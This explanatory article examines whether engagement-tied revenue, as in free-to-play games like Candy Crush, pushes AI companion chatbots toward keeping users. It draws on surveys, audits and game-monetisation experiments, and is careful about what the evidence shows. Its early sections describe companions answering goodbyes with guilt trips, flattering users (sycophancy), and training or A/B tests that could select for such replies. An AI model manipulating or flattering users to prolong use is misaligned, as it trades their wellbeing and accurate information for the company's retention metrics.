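# Freemium game design and AI companions: does revenue tied to time spent make chatbots try to keep their users?

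## Free-to-play games, AI companions and the question that links them

Freemium is a pricing model in which a company gives away the basic version of a product and charges for extras. In games it is called free-to-play. Many AI companions, which are chatbots built for an ongoing personal relationship or role-play rather than for tasks, use the same model. In both industries most users never pay, and a non-paying user who stops opening the app will never start paying. Game designers have spent years working out how to keep people playing until some of them spend. The suspicion is that AI companions now do something similar through conversation, with replies that keep people chatting because the company earns from their time.

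### A puzzle game and a companion app

In Candy Crush Saga, which the company King released on phones in 2012, the player swaps sweets on a grid to line up three or more of a kind. A player who fails a level loses a life. The player can hold up to five lives and gets one back every thirty minutes, so regaining all five takes two and a half hours. A player who has run out can wait, ask friends for help, or buy a refill with gold bars, a currency that King sells for real money. Waiting is free, but it gives the player a reason to open the game again later.

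Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017, is a companion app with a free tier and a subscription. A new user answers a long questionnaire about their wishes and their mental health, then designs a single companion, an animated figure in a room the user can also customise. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an audit of five companion apps led from Trinity College Dublin, reports that Replika's diary and memory features strengthen the illusion that the character stays active after the user closes the app. Both products therefore have something ready when the user returns. The game has five new lives, and Replika has a character that seems to have been active in the meantime.

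Conversion, a free user's first payment, is rare among companion users. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, cites research by the ad quality firm Deepsee.io that puts subscribers below 5% of users across the category. Character.AI, a much larger service on which users write the characters, offered a free tier and a $9.99 monthly subscription. It had more than twenty million monthly users in May 2026. Users who never subscribe can still bring in money through advertising. HiWaifu, another app in the Dublin audit, plays a full-screen video ad every time the user opens a chat.

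Lawmakers have had to decide which systems count as AI companions. As Rijo explains, a California law of 2025 covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across many interactions. New York's narrower definition covers systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Both states exempt customer service bots, and California also exempts bots inside video games. Neither definition depends on whether the company calls its product a companion. This affects how many people count as companion users, because a great many look for company in ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant.

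### How many people use them

The most quoted figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's media. Robb and Mann surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. The questionnaire described companions as "digital friends or characters" and named Character.AI and Replika, but it also counted ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager used them as companions.

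That wording probably pushed the number up. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some respondents may have confused companions with ordinary chatbots, and another survey supports this concern. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), based on 1,458 American teenagers that autumn, reports that 64% used any AI chatbot at all, a smaller share than had supposedly tried a companion some months before. In households earning under $75,000 a year, 14% of teenagers used Character.AI, compared with 7% in higher-income households. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Even in Robb and Mann's sample, only 33% used companions for social interaction or relationships. These figures suggest that about one American teenager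 in ten uses Character.AI, the best-known dedicated companion service, and that a larger minority sometimes treats a chatbot as company.

Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a figure of 27% for American adult internet users, but using a chatbot for amusement was enough to be counted. Of the people in that 27%, 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat. In the same group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, or about 2% of all American adult internet users. Most companionship with AI therefore seems to take place on general assistants. An argument about the business model of companion apps does not necessarily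 apply to these assistants, even though ChatGPT also has a free tier and a subscription.

Companies' own totals are far higher and harder to check. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) lists over 660 million users for the Chinese service XiaoIce, 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million for Chai and 2.5 million for Replika. Rijo notes that nobody has audited the XiaoIce figure. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of active companion apps that rose from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025.

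### Staying, using and benefiting

Retention is the share of users still active a given number of days after joining, and churn is the share who have left. If 1,000 people install an app on Monday and 200 are still active a week later, its seven-day retention is 20%. Engagement is a looser word for measured use, such as minutes, messages, session length or days active.

None of these numbers measures benefit. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) summarises a 2026 survey of Americans aged 9 to 17. In the survey, 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly, but only 11% of the teenage users enjoyed it "a lot". This gap between use and enjoyment was wider than for any other screen medium in the survey. One explanation given in the summary is that young people treat AI as a tool, and people don't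 expect to love a tool. Enjoyment is also an imperfect measure of benefit. The standard that matters here is users' interests, meaning their wellbeing and what they would endorse on reflection, rather than what they click on or keep doing.

Retention-seeking behaviour is chatbot output that tends to prolong or renew use for reasons other than being useful to the user. One example is a companion that responds to a goodbye with a guilt trip. A maths tutor's follow-up question also prolongs the session, but it does not count because it helps the pupil. The term describes the output's tendency and does not assume that the model aims to keep users.

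Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. People often confuse it with retention-seeking. The two overlap because many people return to a source of praise, but each can occur without the other. A chatbot's praise for a bad business plan could lead a user to close the app and resign from their job, and an argument with a chatbot could keep a user up until two in the morning without any flattery. Robb and Mann write that companions "are designed to be particularly engaging" through sycophancy. This both describes the behaviour and makes a claim about why companies built it in, and the description could be right even if that claim is wrong.

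### How users' reactions reach a chatbot's replies

A large language model, the kind of program behind these chatbots, first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. This makes it fluent but not a good conversation partner. In a later stage, people compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one. From many thousands of these choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to replies that more closely resemble the ones people preferred. The developer then has the chatbot generate replies, scores them, and adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The signal can also come from users instead of paid raters, through a thumbs-up or through behaviour such as sending another message. Training shifts the chatbot toward whatever the signal rewards, so if raters like hearing that they are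 right, it will tell them so more often.

Companies also compare finished versions of a product in A/B tests. Suppose a company randomly assigns 100,000 new users to its current model and another 100,000 to a candidate model. A week later, 20,000 users of the current model are still active, compared with 21,000 users of the candidate. Chance would almost never produce such a gap in groups that large, so the company can attribute it to the candidate. But the retention figures don't show why people came back. The candidate may be better at remembering what users tell it, or at making them feel guilty. A company that releases the winner of every such test could eventually end up with a retention-seeking chatbot, even if no employee ever wrote a manipulative line.

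### The chain from revenue to harm

The hypothesis that revenue makes chatbots try to keep their users consists of five linked claims, any one of which can be false even if the others are true.

1. *Revenue depends on time.* An advertisement at every chat opening fits this well. A flat subscription fits it less well, because ten minutes and ten hours a month bring in the same fee while every reply costs the company computing power. The company then gains only if heavy users are likelier to subscribe or slower to cancel.

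2. *The company therefore tracks engagement.* Almost any app company does, if only to notice when something breaks. The claim has force only where employees make decisions by those numbers.

3. *Engagement shapes the interface, the training or the choice of model version.* A company might use its data to time notifications and never let them near the model.

4. *The chatbot's behaviour changes.* Selecting for retention could just as well favour quick replies and a good memory, which keep people around by serving them better.

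5. *Users lose by it.* In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 42% of daily AI users aged 9 to 17 said a month without AI would be hard. That could be dependence, or it could be what people would say of any tool they rely on for homework.

De Freitas reasons that companion apps typically earn from engagement and so have an incentive to make users feel responsible for the chatbot, and cites an audit of manipulative farewells as direct evidence. The incentive is plausible and the farewells are documented, but these facts don't establish that one caused the other. Language models are trained on a great deal of romantic fiction, in which lovers usually don't take goodbyes calmly, so they could produce such farewells without any influence from revenue. Similarly, training on approval ratings could produce flattery even at a company that earned nothing from longer chats.

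If revenue causes the behaviour, the behaviour should change when a company changes how it charges, and be weaker in products that earn nothing from extra time. Either finding would be stronger evidence, and internal records of why a company chose one model version over another would be better still.

### Design, selection and goals

In Elon University's survey, 27% of adults who used AI for social or emotional purposes said their bot at times wants to keep them talking. "Wants" could mean any of three things here, and each would need different evidence to support it.

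The mildest is that the company designed the app to retain users. Rauh and colleagues found that when someone closes a chat in HiWaifu, a pop-up suggests similar characters to talk to. Linky, also in their audit, sets new tasks every day and has a game centre with slot machines. None of these features requires a language model, and a researcher can document them with screenshots. Rauh and colleagues count such a feature as a dark pattern if it steers users' choices to the company's benefit and the users' detriment, whether or not the designer intended this. An audit using that definition can establish how a screen affects users, but not why the company designed it that way. Written instructions to the model also count as design. On Character.AI, where users had created more than eighteen million characters, a user who described a character as a jealous boyfriend would presumably get a chatbot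 that acted jealous.

A stronger claim is that the company selected the model's replies because they retain users, by rewarding them in training or by keeping the version that won an A/B test. Screenshots alone can't establish this, so the evidence has to come from training methods, test results or the company's account of them. The claim can be true even if the model doesn't represent retention at all. A moth can match the bark of a tree without planning to deceive birds, because birds ate the moths that stood out. Similarly, a chatbot might end every reply with a question because versions that did so kept more users.

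The strongest claim is that the model itself pursues retention as a goal. A single transcript of a chatbot clinging to a user who says goodbye can't establish this, because a habit can look identical to a goal in one conversation. The two should differ when circumstances change. If closing questions drove the user away, a model with only the habit of asking them would continue, while a model with the goal would stop and try something else, including methods that no one had rewarded in training.

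## How free-to-play games earn money from players' time

The first claim in the chain is that revenue depends on time. Free-to-play games are a good test of this claim because analytics firms and economists have studied their revenue for more than a decade. A game company has often paid for the advertisement that brought in a new player, and it recovers that money only if the player keeps playing and either buys something or watches advertisements.

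### From install to payment

Most players quit a mobile game soon after installing it. GameAnalytics' *2026 Mobile & PC Gaming Benchmarks* (2026) covers 16,262 mobile games that had at least 1,000 monthly players in 2025. In the median game, about 22% of new players returned the day after installing, just under 4% were active on day 7, and about 0.7% were active on day 30. The top 1% of games kept 64–68% of players on day 1 and 13–15% on day 30.

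Conversion is rare too, though the rate depends on the period measured. GamesBeat's *Only 0.15 percent of mobile gamers account for 50 percent of all in-game revenue* reports that the analytics firm Swrve found 1.5% of active players bought something in January 2014. Two years later Swrve's figure was 1.9%, and those buyers spent an average of $24.66 a month, according to Android Authority. Daily rates are usually lower. In GameAnalytics data from 2018, 0.4% of players bought something on a given day in the median game, and about 1.2% did in a strong game.

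Some companies do far better. Playtika (2025), the Israeli company behind Bingo Blitz, reported that 354,000 people, or 4.3% of its daily players, paid on an average day in the third quarter of 2025. The market data site Finviz lists its average daily revenue that quarter as $0.89 per daily player. If all of that came from purchases, the average person who paid on a given day spent about $21.

The advertising company Moloco studied 55 games launched between January 2024 and September 2025. WN Hub's *Less than 2% of mobile releases in 2025...* reports that about a third of paying users bought only once. Revenue per paying user grew because the others kept buying, and in the games that relied most on big spenders, a paying user brought in three and a half times as much, on average, by the end of the first year as in the launch month.

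Advertising brings in money from players who don't make purchases. *Predicting Customer Lifetime Value in Free-to-Play Games* (2022) describes it as the second main source of revenue after purchases. AppLovin, whose software places ads in mobile games and other apps, took in $2.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *AppLovin posts record revenue of $2.2bn in Q3* (2026). Ads can also lead to purchases, because The Conversation notes that some players pay just to remove them.

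### What a small rise in retention is worth

Game companies combine retention and revenue in a single number, lifetime value, which is the total revenue they expect from one user less the cost of serving that user. One way to write it is:

LTV = Σ r(t) × [m(t) − c(t)], summed over the days t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here r(t) is the probability that a player is active t days after installing, m(t) is the average revenue from an active player on that day, and c(t) is the cost of serving them. The sum of r(t) over all days is the expected number of days on which a new player will play. Viljanen, Airola and colleagues (2017) use this relationship in *Measuring Player Retention and Monetization using the Mean Cumulative Function* to estimate a game's value before all its players have quit. The company profits from a player if their lifetime value exceeds what it paid to acquire them.

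Suppose a successful game has 100,000 installs, and its players are active at these invented but plausible rates over the first 180 days:

| Days after install | Number of days | Average share active | Active days per install |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1–6 | 6 | 22% | 1.32 |
| 7–29 | 23 | 7% | 1.61 |
| 30–179 | 150 | 2% | 3.00 |
| Total | 180 | | 6.93 |

If each active day brings in $0.50 and costs nothing to serve, an install is worth about $3.47, and all 100,000 installs are worth $346,500. If each install costs $3 to acquire, the company makes a profit of $46,500.

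Now suppose a redesign raises the share of players active on a typical day after day 30 from 2% to 2.5%, or five more players for every 1,000 installs. Active days per install rise from 6.93 to 7.68, and revenue rises by 11%, to $384,000. Profit rises by 81%, to $84,000, because the installs cost the same as before. The company could spend some of the gain on outbidding rivals for new players.

This calculation assumes that the extra days are worth as much as the average day, but their value depends on which players stay. If the redesign mainly keeps people who never buy anything, and each brings in five cents a day from ads, it adds only $3,750.

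### A few players supply much of the money

The industry calls its biggest spenders whales. In *The Many Faces of Monetisation*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) examined $4.7 billion of spending by 69 million players across 2,873 mobile games over 624 days. In some games, which they call uniform, spenders paid roughly similar amounts. In those they call hyper-Pareto, the top 1% of spenders supplied about 38% of revenue. Games Globally's *Mobile Game Monetization*, a summary of the same research, reports that just under 12% of the games were hyper-Pareto. Top spenders in hyper-Pareto games paid an average of about $1,700 each, compared with $19 in uniform games. Simulated casinos relied most on their top 1%. In the most extreme game, the top 1% spent an average of $66,285 each. The transaction records don't show whether these people could afford what they spent.

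These percentages refer to spenders, and most players aren't spenders. If 2% of a game's players ever pay, the top 1% of its spenders are one player in 5,000. Other studies count differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. *Customer Lifetime Value in Video Games Using Deep Learning and Parametric Models* (2018) reports that about 2% of all players supplied up to half the revenue of Age of Ishtaria, a role-playing game. Moloco defines whales as the top 5% of payers. WN Hub reports that in the games that relied most on whales, whales' share of revenue grew from 53% in the first month to 81% in the tenth. In games with a broader base of payers, it grew from 41% to 54%.

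When a few players supply much of a game's revenue, losing one of them costs the company far more than losing a typical player. Suppose 2% of players supply half the revenue. If a tenth of these players leave, the game loses 0.2% of all its players and 5% of its revenue. To lose another 5% of revenue from the remaining players, it would have to lose 9.8% of its player base. A company that tests two versions of a game and chooses by revenue may therefore pick the one that most players like less.

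A game company can't easily tell which players will become whales, the few who spend heavily. Swrve's Reynolds told GamesBeat that "you only see the whales, or high rollers, in retrospect". *Out of the Box Thinking* (2023), which puts the whales' share of revenue at up to 50–80%, presents a model for spotting them while a company is still acquiring users. As long as such predictions are imperfect, a company has a reason to keep a wide group of players so that it doesn't lose the future whales among them.

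### Why time matters when nobody pays by the hour

The formula for a player's lifetime value in a free-to-play game uses the number of active days and the revenue from each day. It doesn't include minutes played, which the game doesn't charge for. This is why it can make financial sense for King to have Candy Crush players wait half an hour for a new life. The wait reduces playing time somewhat but may lead to a purchase or another visit. In the median game in GameAnalytics' data, players spent about 12 minutes a day playing, spread over nearly four sessions.

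Time still matters, partly because people who play longer have more occasions to pay. Someone who plays thirty levels will get stuck more often than someone who plays three, and will see more offers to buy help. They will also see more ads. If a game shows an ad after every second level, someone who plays twice as many levels sees twice as many ads.

A longer history with the game can also make a purchase seem more worthwhile. A player who has spent six months building a virtual city has more to lose by quitting than someone who installed the game yesterday, and more use for a new decoration. Julian Runge, a marketing researcher quoted in *Why Free-to-Play Apps Can Ignore the Old Rules About Cutting Prices* (Waikar, 2022), describes a loop in which a paid upgrade makes the free part of the product more enjoyable, which makes the next upgrade more valuable. This need not be against the player's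 interests, since people buy better equipment for any hobby they keep up. But the same attachment could make someone keep paying for a game they no longer enjoy, because stopping would mean abandoning what they had built.

All this extra play costs the company almost nothing. Much of a typical mobile game runs on the player's own phone, and virtual goods such as gold bars are just database entries. Runge puts the marginal cost of producing them at zero, so even a heavily discounted sale is nearly all profit. A game company can therefore welcome an hour of play that has only a slight chance of leading to a purchase, while a chatbot company has to weigh that chance against the computing cost of every reply.

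### Does payment follow time?

People who love a game tend to play it more and spend more on it, so a correlation between time and spending doesn't show that extra time causes extra spending. PocketGamer.biz's *Only 2,500 of 190,000 mobile games...* (2026) reports that in the whale-dependent games Moloco studied, only about 15% of eventual whales made their first purchase in the launch month. Moloco counted from the game's release, not from each player's install, so many of these whales could have arrived late and paid on their first day. The figure therefore doesn't show that heavy spending takes months of play to develop.

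A game company's revenue can hold up while its audience shrinks. In the third quarter of 2026, Playtika's daily players fell by 13% from a year earlier but its revenue stayed flat at $673.8 million, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Playtika calls off sale search as Q3 revenue holds flat at $674m* (2026). Revenue per daily player must have risen by about 15%. The company had cut its marketing, so it may have stopped paying to attract people who were unlikely to spend money. Its mix of games was also changing. In the previous quarter, according to Game Industry Library, revenue from Disney Solitaire had nearly quadrupled in a year while revenue from Bingo Blitz had fallen.

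*Paying Customer, not Necessarily a Retained Customer in Freemium Games* (2024), a study of the role-playing game Dealers Only Squad, found that players who made their first purchase later were more likely to keep playing. Each day's delay between signing up and the first purchase was associated with next-day retention that was 0.29 percentage points higher and seven-day retention that was 1.35 points higher. Many companies instead push for a first purchase as early as possible, on the theory that a player who has paid will stay. The study suggests that buying early can spoil the game and drive players away, which is possible because a player who buys their way past the early challenges may have less left to do. However, players weren't randomly assigned to pay early or late, and someone who first pays on day 20 has already stayed for 20 days. The study also compared payers only with one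 another, so it doesn't show that payers leave sooner than people who never pay.

Experiments avoid this problem. Levitt, List and colleagues (2016), in *Quantity discounts on a virtual good*, worked with King to vary the price of gold bars for more than 14 million players. For three months, different groups saw discounts of 9% to more than 70% on large purchases. Players bought more bars but paid so much less for each that revenue hardly changed. The deepest discounts increased the number of bars bought by up to 44.9%, according to Wawro (2016) in *Big discounts on bulk IAP buys in mobile games barely affect earnings*. Almost nobody started paying because of the discounts. Peters (2016), in *Economics study finds volume discounts don't increase profitability for video game*, reports that under the largest discounts, small and infrequent buyers spent more while big buyers spent less.

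This fits the idea that players pay because of events in the game, such as getting stuck on a level they care about, and that a discount can't substitute for those events. But the experiment didn't vary playing time, so it can't confirm the idea. The discounts also applied to bulk purchases, which are poorly suited to attracting players who have never paid.

Offers aimed at new players had a different result. Runge and two colleagues randomly assigned more than 160,000 people who had downloaded a city-building puzzle game to receive either regular discounts on bundles of in-game currency or no discounts. Over six months, Waikar reports, the discounts raised the conversion of free players into paying ones by 37% and revenue by nearly 24%. Offers that began at install produced the most buyers, but there was some evidence that offers beginning after 25 days produced the most revenue in the longer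 term. This is better evidence for waiting than the Dealers Only Squad figures, because the experiment randomly assigned when players' offers began.

An experiment with free currency comes closer to testing whether more play leads to more payment. *Results of a massive experiment on virtual currency endowments and money demand* reports that players of an online game who received more virtual currency played more and also bought more of that currency, although one would expect the gift to reduce their need to buy it. The extra play may have created new uses for the currency, but the gift could also have changed what players thought was a normal balance. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

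## How game progression holds attention and prompts payment

Progression is the sequence of goals, levels, waits and rewards that moves a player through a game. It gives players a reason to keep going, and a company can slow it down and sell ways to speed it up. But if the company slows it too much, people quit before they pay. Researchers have tested this trade-off on hundreds of thousands of players, and in the largest of these experiments the company earned more when it made the game easier.

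### Waits, appointments and streaks

The lives in Candy Crush are an energy timer, a stock that playing uses up and time refills. The cap matters as much as the wait. Lives stop accumulating at five, so a player who has slept for eight hours has no more than one who was away for less than three. Someone who wants as much free play as possible therefore has to open the game several times a day. A player has a reason to pay when the lives run out just as they think the next attempt will succeed.

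*Dark Patterns in the Design of Games* (Zagal, Björk and Lewis, 2013) describes a stricter version called playing by appointment. In FarmVille, a farming game on Facebook, players plant crops that ripen after a fixed number of hours. If they don't harvest in time, the crops wither and lose their value, in most cases within a day, so players have to arrange their day around the farm. Zagal and colleagues don't object to appointments that players can ignore. For example, some Pokémon come out only at night, but players can finish the game without catching them.

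In SimCity Social, another game in the paper, players used energy to collect resources from houses and factories, and the city grew faster than their energy allowance did. They could therefore do less and less in each visit unless they paid. They could hardly have foreseen this when they started.

Zagal and colleagues count a pattern as dark only if the designer intends it to give players a bad experience that is against their best interests and likely to happen without their consent. This is narrower than the definition in the Dublin audit of companion apps, which doesn't require intent. Under the consent condition, the withering crops are not a dark pattern for a player who understands them and likes having a schedule.

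A daily streak counts how many days in a row someone has played, and usually resets to zero after a missed day. At first the player returns for the reward, but after sixty days they may return mainly to avoid losing the streak. Streaks can also encourage payment indirectly. For *A Simulation Study on the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mobile Games*, Felbauer (2024) built a puzzle game that gave free power-ups to people who played daily and also sold power-ups in its shop. The free ones work as samples, and each daily visit is another chance to see the shop.

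### Coins, loot boxes and season passes

Players buy in-app currency at one time and spend it at another. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025), in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, studied a puzzle game, much like Candy Crush, that gives every new player 70 free coins. About half of the players had used some coins before they passed level 20, so they were used to spending them by the time coins cost money.

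In-game currency also makes prices harder to compare. *From Motivating to Manipulative* (Hadan, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2024) points out that prices in the shop of Overwatch 2, a team shooting game, don't match the amounts of currency on sale. Suppose an outfit costs 1,900 coins and the company sells coins in packs of 1,000. The buyer needs two packs and has 100 coins left over, which are worthless unless the buyer spends them on something else.

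A loot box is a virtual container that holds a random reward. Players can earn boxes through play or buy them. Any box could hold the rare item, so players may keep opening them after a disappointing one. The cost is easy to underestimate. If a box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing the item a player wants, getting that item costs $200 on average, and about 37% of players who buy a hundred boxes still won't have it.

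A season pass, or battle pass, rewards players for reaching successive levels before a deadline. In the Overwatch 2 pass that Hadan and colleagues examined, each level took 10,000 experience points, and 80 of the rewards went only to people who had paid for the premium version. In the first season, premium buyers could unlock a new character at level 1, while everyone else had to reach level 55. Each weekly challenge gave 5,000 points, so a player who completed eleven a week would need about ten weeks to reach level 55 from those challenges alone.

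Buying a battle pass can increase playing time as well as result from it. Buyers get most of what they paid for only by playing, and their progress resets when the season ends, so they have a reason to log in even on evenings when they would rather do something else.

Overwatch also allows a comparison of revenue models, because its owner, Blizzard, changed how it charged. The first game, released in 2016, had to be bought up front. Its 2022 successor kept the core game but was free, and Hadan and colleagues identified deceptive patterns in nine mechanics introduced with the change. This is some evidence that the revenue model shapes design, but the comparison isn't clean. The first game already sold loot boxes even though players had paid up front, and fashions in game design changed over the six years between the releases.

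### A week in a puzzle game

In the puzzle game that Ascarza and colleagues studied, players won 39% of rounds, and a round took about two minutes. Players lose a life only when they fail a round, so five lives last about eight rounds, or a little over 15 minutes.

A player might start at level 35 on Monday evening, win three rounds, lose five and run out of lives. Before some rounds she has to watch a video ad of 10 to 30 seconds. By Tuesday morning her lives are back, but level 38 is much harder than the ones before it. Some levels in this game take two or three attempts and others take twenty or more. She loses all five lives at breakfast. In the evening she spends some of her free coins on a booster that leaves fewer colours on the board, and she completes the level.

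On Wednesday she clears levels 39 and 40 and reaches a gate, which the game places every twenty levels from level 40. She can wait five days for level 41 or pay coins worth about $1 to continue immediately. Ascarza and colleagues found that players who paid at a gate had passed more new levels that day than players who didn't, so the company is most likely to make a sale after a good session. She decides to wait. She replays an old level on Thursday, finds it dull and doesn't open the game again until the gate lifts on Monday.

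She might also never return. Players were more likely to quit for good at gates than at ordinary levels, but the company kept the gates because they brought in a lot of money. More than 99% of the players who left within 28 days of installing had never spent money, so the company lost almost no paying customers, though it lost whatever those players might have spent later.

### Making the game easier

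Difficulty involves the same trade-off. Across the first hundred levels, players were more likely to spend money during a round on a harder level, with a correlation of 0.55. The share of players who quit after reaching a level correlated more strongly with difficulty, at 0.88. These figures don't show whether the extra spending on hard levels exceeds the revenue lost when players quit.

The company ran a randomised trial that comes closer to an answer, and Ascarza and colleagues analysed it. It covered 330,000 people who had passed level 20 and had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week, a sign that they were about to leave. The company assigned about 42% of them to an easier game. Each midnight, its software counted the rounds each player in this group had played over the past seven days. If the count was below 20, pieces of the same colour were more likely to appear together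 the next day, and special pieces were more common. The changes were largest for people who had played five rounds or fewer. The levels and their goals stayed the same. The control group kept the normal boards.

On the first day, the easier boards raised the chance of winning a round from 37% to 51%.

| Outcome in the trial by Ascarza and colleagues | Normal game | Easier game |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds played on the first day | 5.6 | 6.8 |
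| New levels passed on the first day | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Played again the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Played again within seven days | 64.3% | 66.8% |
| Chance of using a booster or other extra in a given round | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Rounds with a money purchase on the first day, per 1,000 players | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Chance of a money purchase in a given round while at a gate | 0.11% | 0.12% |

In any single round, players with the easier game were less likely to use help, because they needed it less. But they played more rounds, and at the gates they used more coins and were more willing to pay. The evidence that they spent more money at the gates is weaker than the evidence for the other results, and much weaker than the evidence that they used more coins there. After a month, the group with the easier game had played on one more day and for ten more rounds per person, an increase of about 20%, and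 had spent more money, which was the opposite of what the company had expected.

The trial shows that a company can earn more from players close to leaving by giving them a better time than by frustrating them into buying help. It included only people who had been playing little, so it doesn't show that an easier game would earn more from keen players. It also doesn't show that removing every obstacle would earn more, because the gates stayed in place and part of the extra spending went on passing them.

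It is less clear whether the players were better off. Players could not see the company's change, so those who started winning may have thought they had improved. Zagal and colleagues accept this kind of trick when it makes a game more enjoyable, such as when racing games speed up the cars behind the leader. The players in the trial may well have enjoyed winning more often, but Ascarza and colleagues measured play and spending, not enjoyment.

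Electronic Arts, one of the largest game publishers, had already used a similar idea in several live games. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017) describes its system, which represents a game as a network of states, such as a player's first or fifth attempt at a level, with probabilities of moving between them or quitting. Changing the difficulty changes those probabilities, and the system looks for the settings that keep a player in the network longest. Engagement rose by up to 9%, but there was no clear effect on revenue, so extra play doesn't always bring in extra money.

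### Choosing opponents to keep people playing

In games where people play against each other, the company can influence who wins by choosing the opponents. The usual approach is to match players of similar skill, but *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) proposed matching players so that as few as possible stop playing.

In data from an Electronic Arts game, 5.1% of players stopped for at least a week after three losses in a row, but only 2.6–2.7% did after two losses followed by a win. After three wins in a row, 3.7% stopped, which suggests that constant winning isn't ideal either. A matchmaking method based on this data estimates each player's risk of leaving after a win, a loss or a draw, and weights these risks by how likely each result is against a particular opponent. It then pairs everyone in the queue to minimize the total risk.

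The mathematics also shows when fair matches are the best choice. Suppose that the risk of leaving, c, depends only on the result of the next match, and that evenly matched players tend to draw. Fair matches keep the most people if

c(win) + c(loss) > 2 × c(draw)

If the inequality is reversed, fair matches are the worst choice. A player's recent results also mattered in the data, so the best opponent for someone on a losing streak may be a weaker player whom they will probably beat.

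Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation that drew on 36.9 million real matches. With 200 to 500 players in the queue, it kept between 0.3% and 1.1% more of them per round than matching by skill did. With 100 players, it kept about 1% fewer. They calculate that an average gain of 0.7% would grow to 15% over twenty rounds, assuming the gain is the same every round. The test also favoured their method, because the simulated players left according to the same statistical model that the method used to choose their opponents, and real players might not follow that model so closely.

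The paper doesn't show that Electronic Arts ever used this system on its customers. Chen and colleagues write that a company could change the system's goal from reducing the risk that players leave to increasing playing time or spending, without changing the rest of the method. Researchers have continued to develop the idea. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* describes a model that plans matches over time and accounts for how each result affects what players do next.

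### When shorter sessions earn more

A company that charges a subscription may gain if customers play less each day. In *Making the Online World Less Addictive and More Popular*, Albuquerque and Nevskaya (2019) studied World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game that then cost about 50 cents a day. They used records of when people started and stopped playing to model players' decisions and predict what would happen under different rules. They did not test those rules in a field experiment.

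Better-timed rewards and limits on playing time both shortened sessions in the model. They also raised revenue, because players got through the game's content more slowly and stayed subscribed for longer, according to Olin Business School's *Olin researcher uses World of Warcraft to explore screen addiction, solutions* (2019). A player who takes 100 days instead of 60 to run out of interesting content pays the company $50 instead of $30. The company also has fewer hours of play to support.

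Reminders worked less well. Albuquerque and Nevskaya modelled messages that told people how long they had been playing and suggested a break. The messages lengthened subscriptions, but they also led to longer sessions of habitual play. The researchers attributed this to players being left unsatisfied by the interruption.

*The Impact of “Use in Moderation” Corporate Social Marketing (CSM) Campaigns* (Bashirzadeh, Malek and colleagues, 2024) describes a yearlong field experiment in a free-to-play mobile game, in which a company sent people messages encouraging moderation while they were playing excessively. The journal version, *The impact of “use in moderation” corporate social marketing* (2025), reports that the messages reduced excessive play and increased both retention and purchases, but only among people who received one the first time they played excessively. People who already had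 a pattern of excessive play, probably the group that most needs help, didn't benefit in this way, so a company can't rely on well-timed advice to protect them.

### How common the devices are

Chen, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *The Prevalence and Co-occurrences of Dark Patterns*, audited the 50 free-to-play games that earned the most on Google Play in the United States in June 2025. One researcher played each game for about an hour, and another coded the recordings. In their preliminary results, more than 80% of the games contained all four of the most common dark patterns: playing by appointment, in-app currency, paid items that players use up, and psychological manipulation. The average game used more than six distinct forms of psychological manipulation.

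These numbers depend heavily on what counts as a dark pattern. The psychological manipulation category includes false urgency, which few people would defend, but also excessive feedback and the appeal of completing a collection, which children's sticker albums have too. The audit also counts subscriptions as a dark pattern. The audit is better evidence that these devices are standard in successful games than that 80% of those games mistreat their players. An hour of play is also too short to reveal anything that appears only after weeks, such as a late rise in difficulty.

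Games with more psychological manipulation also tended to have more appointments to play and more ways to pay. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *First Contact with Dark Patterns and Deceptive Designs*, saw similar combinations in the opening stages of 18 popular free games from China and Japan. Combining these patterns makes commercial sense because a timer with no refill for sale would only reduce play.

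Neither audit compared successful games with ones that failed, so they can't show whether the patterns made the games successful. Felbauer tested this more directly in his thesis, in which people used versions of his game with and without dark patterns over 30 days. Those with the patterns played more, opened the app more often and made more in-game purchases, but they were less satisfied and trusted the game less. The result comes from a single game built for the study, and the main comparison tested many patterns together. Still, it fits what critics of these patterns would predict, and usage figures alone would not have shown the lower satisfaction.

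### The dispute over harm

Loot boxes face the most serious accusation, that they lead players into gambling problems. In *Between Profit and Player*, Rauan (2026) reviews studies that found that people more involved with loot boxes tended to have more gambling problems, especially among teenagers and young players. He notes that these studies don't prove causation. Loot boxes could teach people to gamble, people who already gamble too much could be drawn to loot boxes, or impulsiveness could lead to both.

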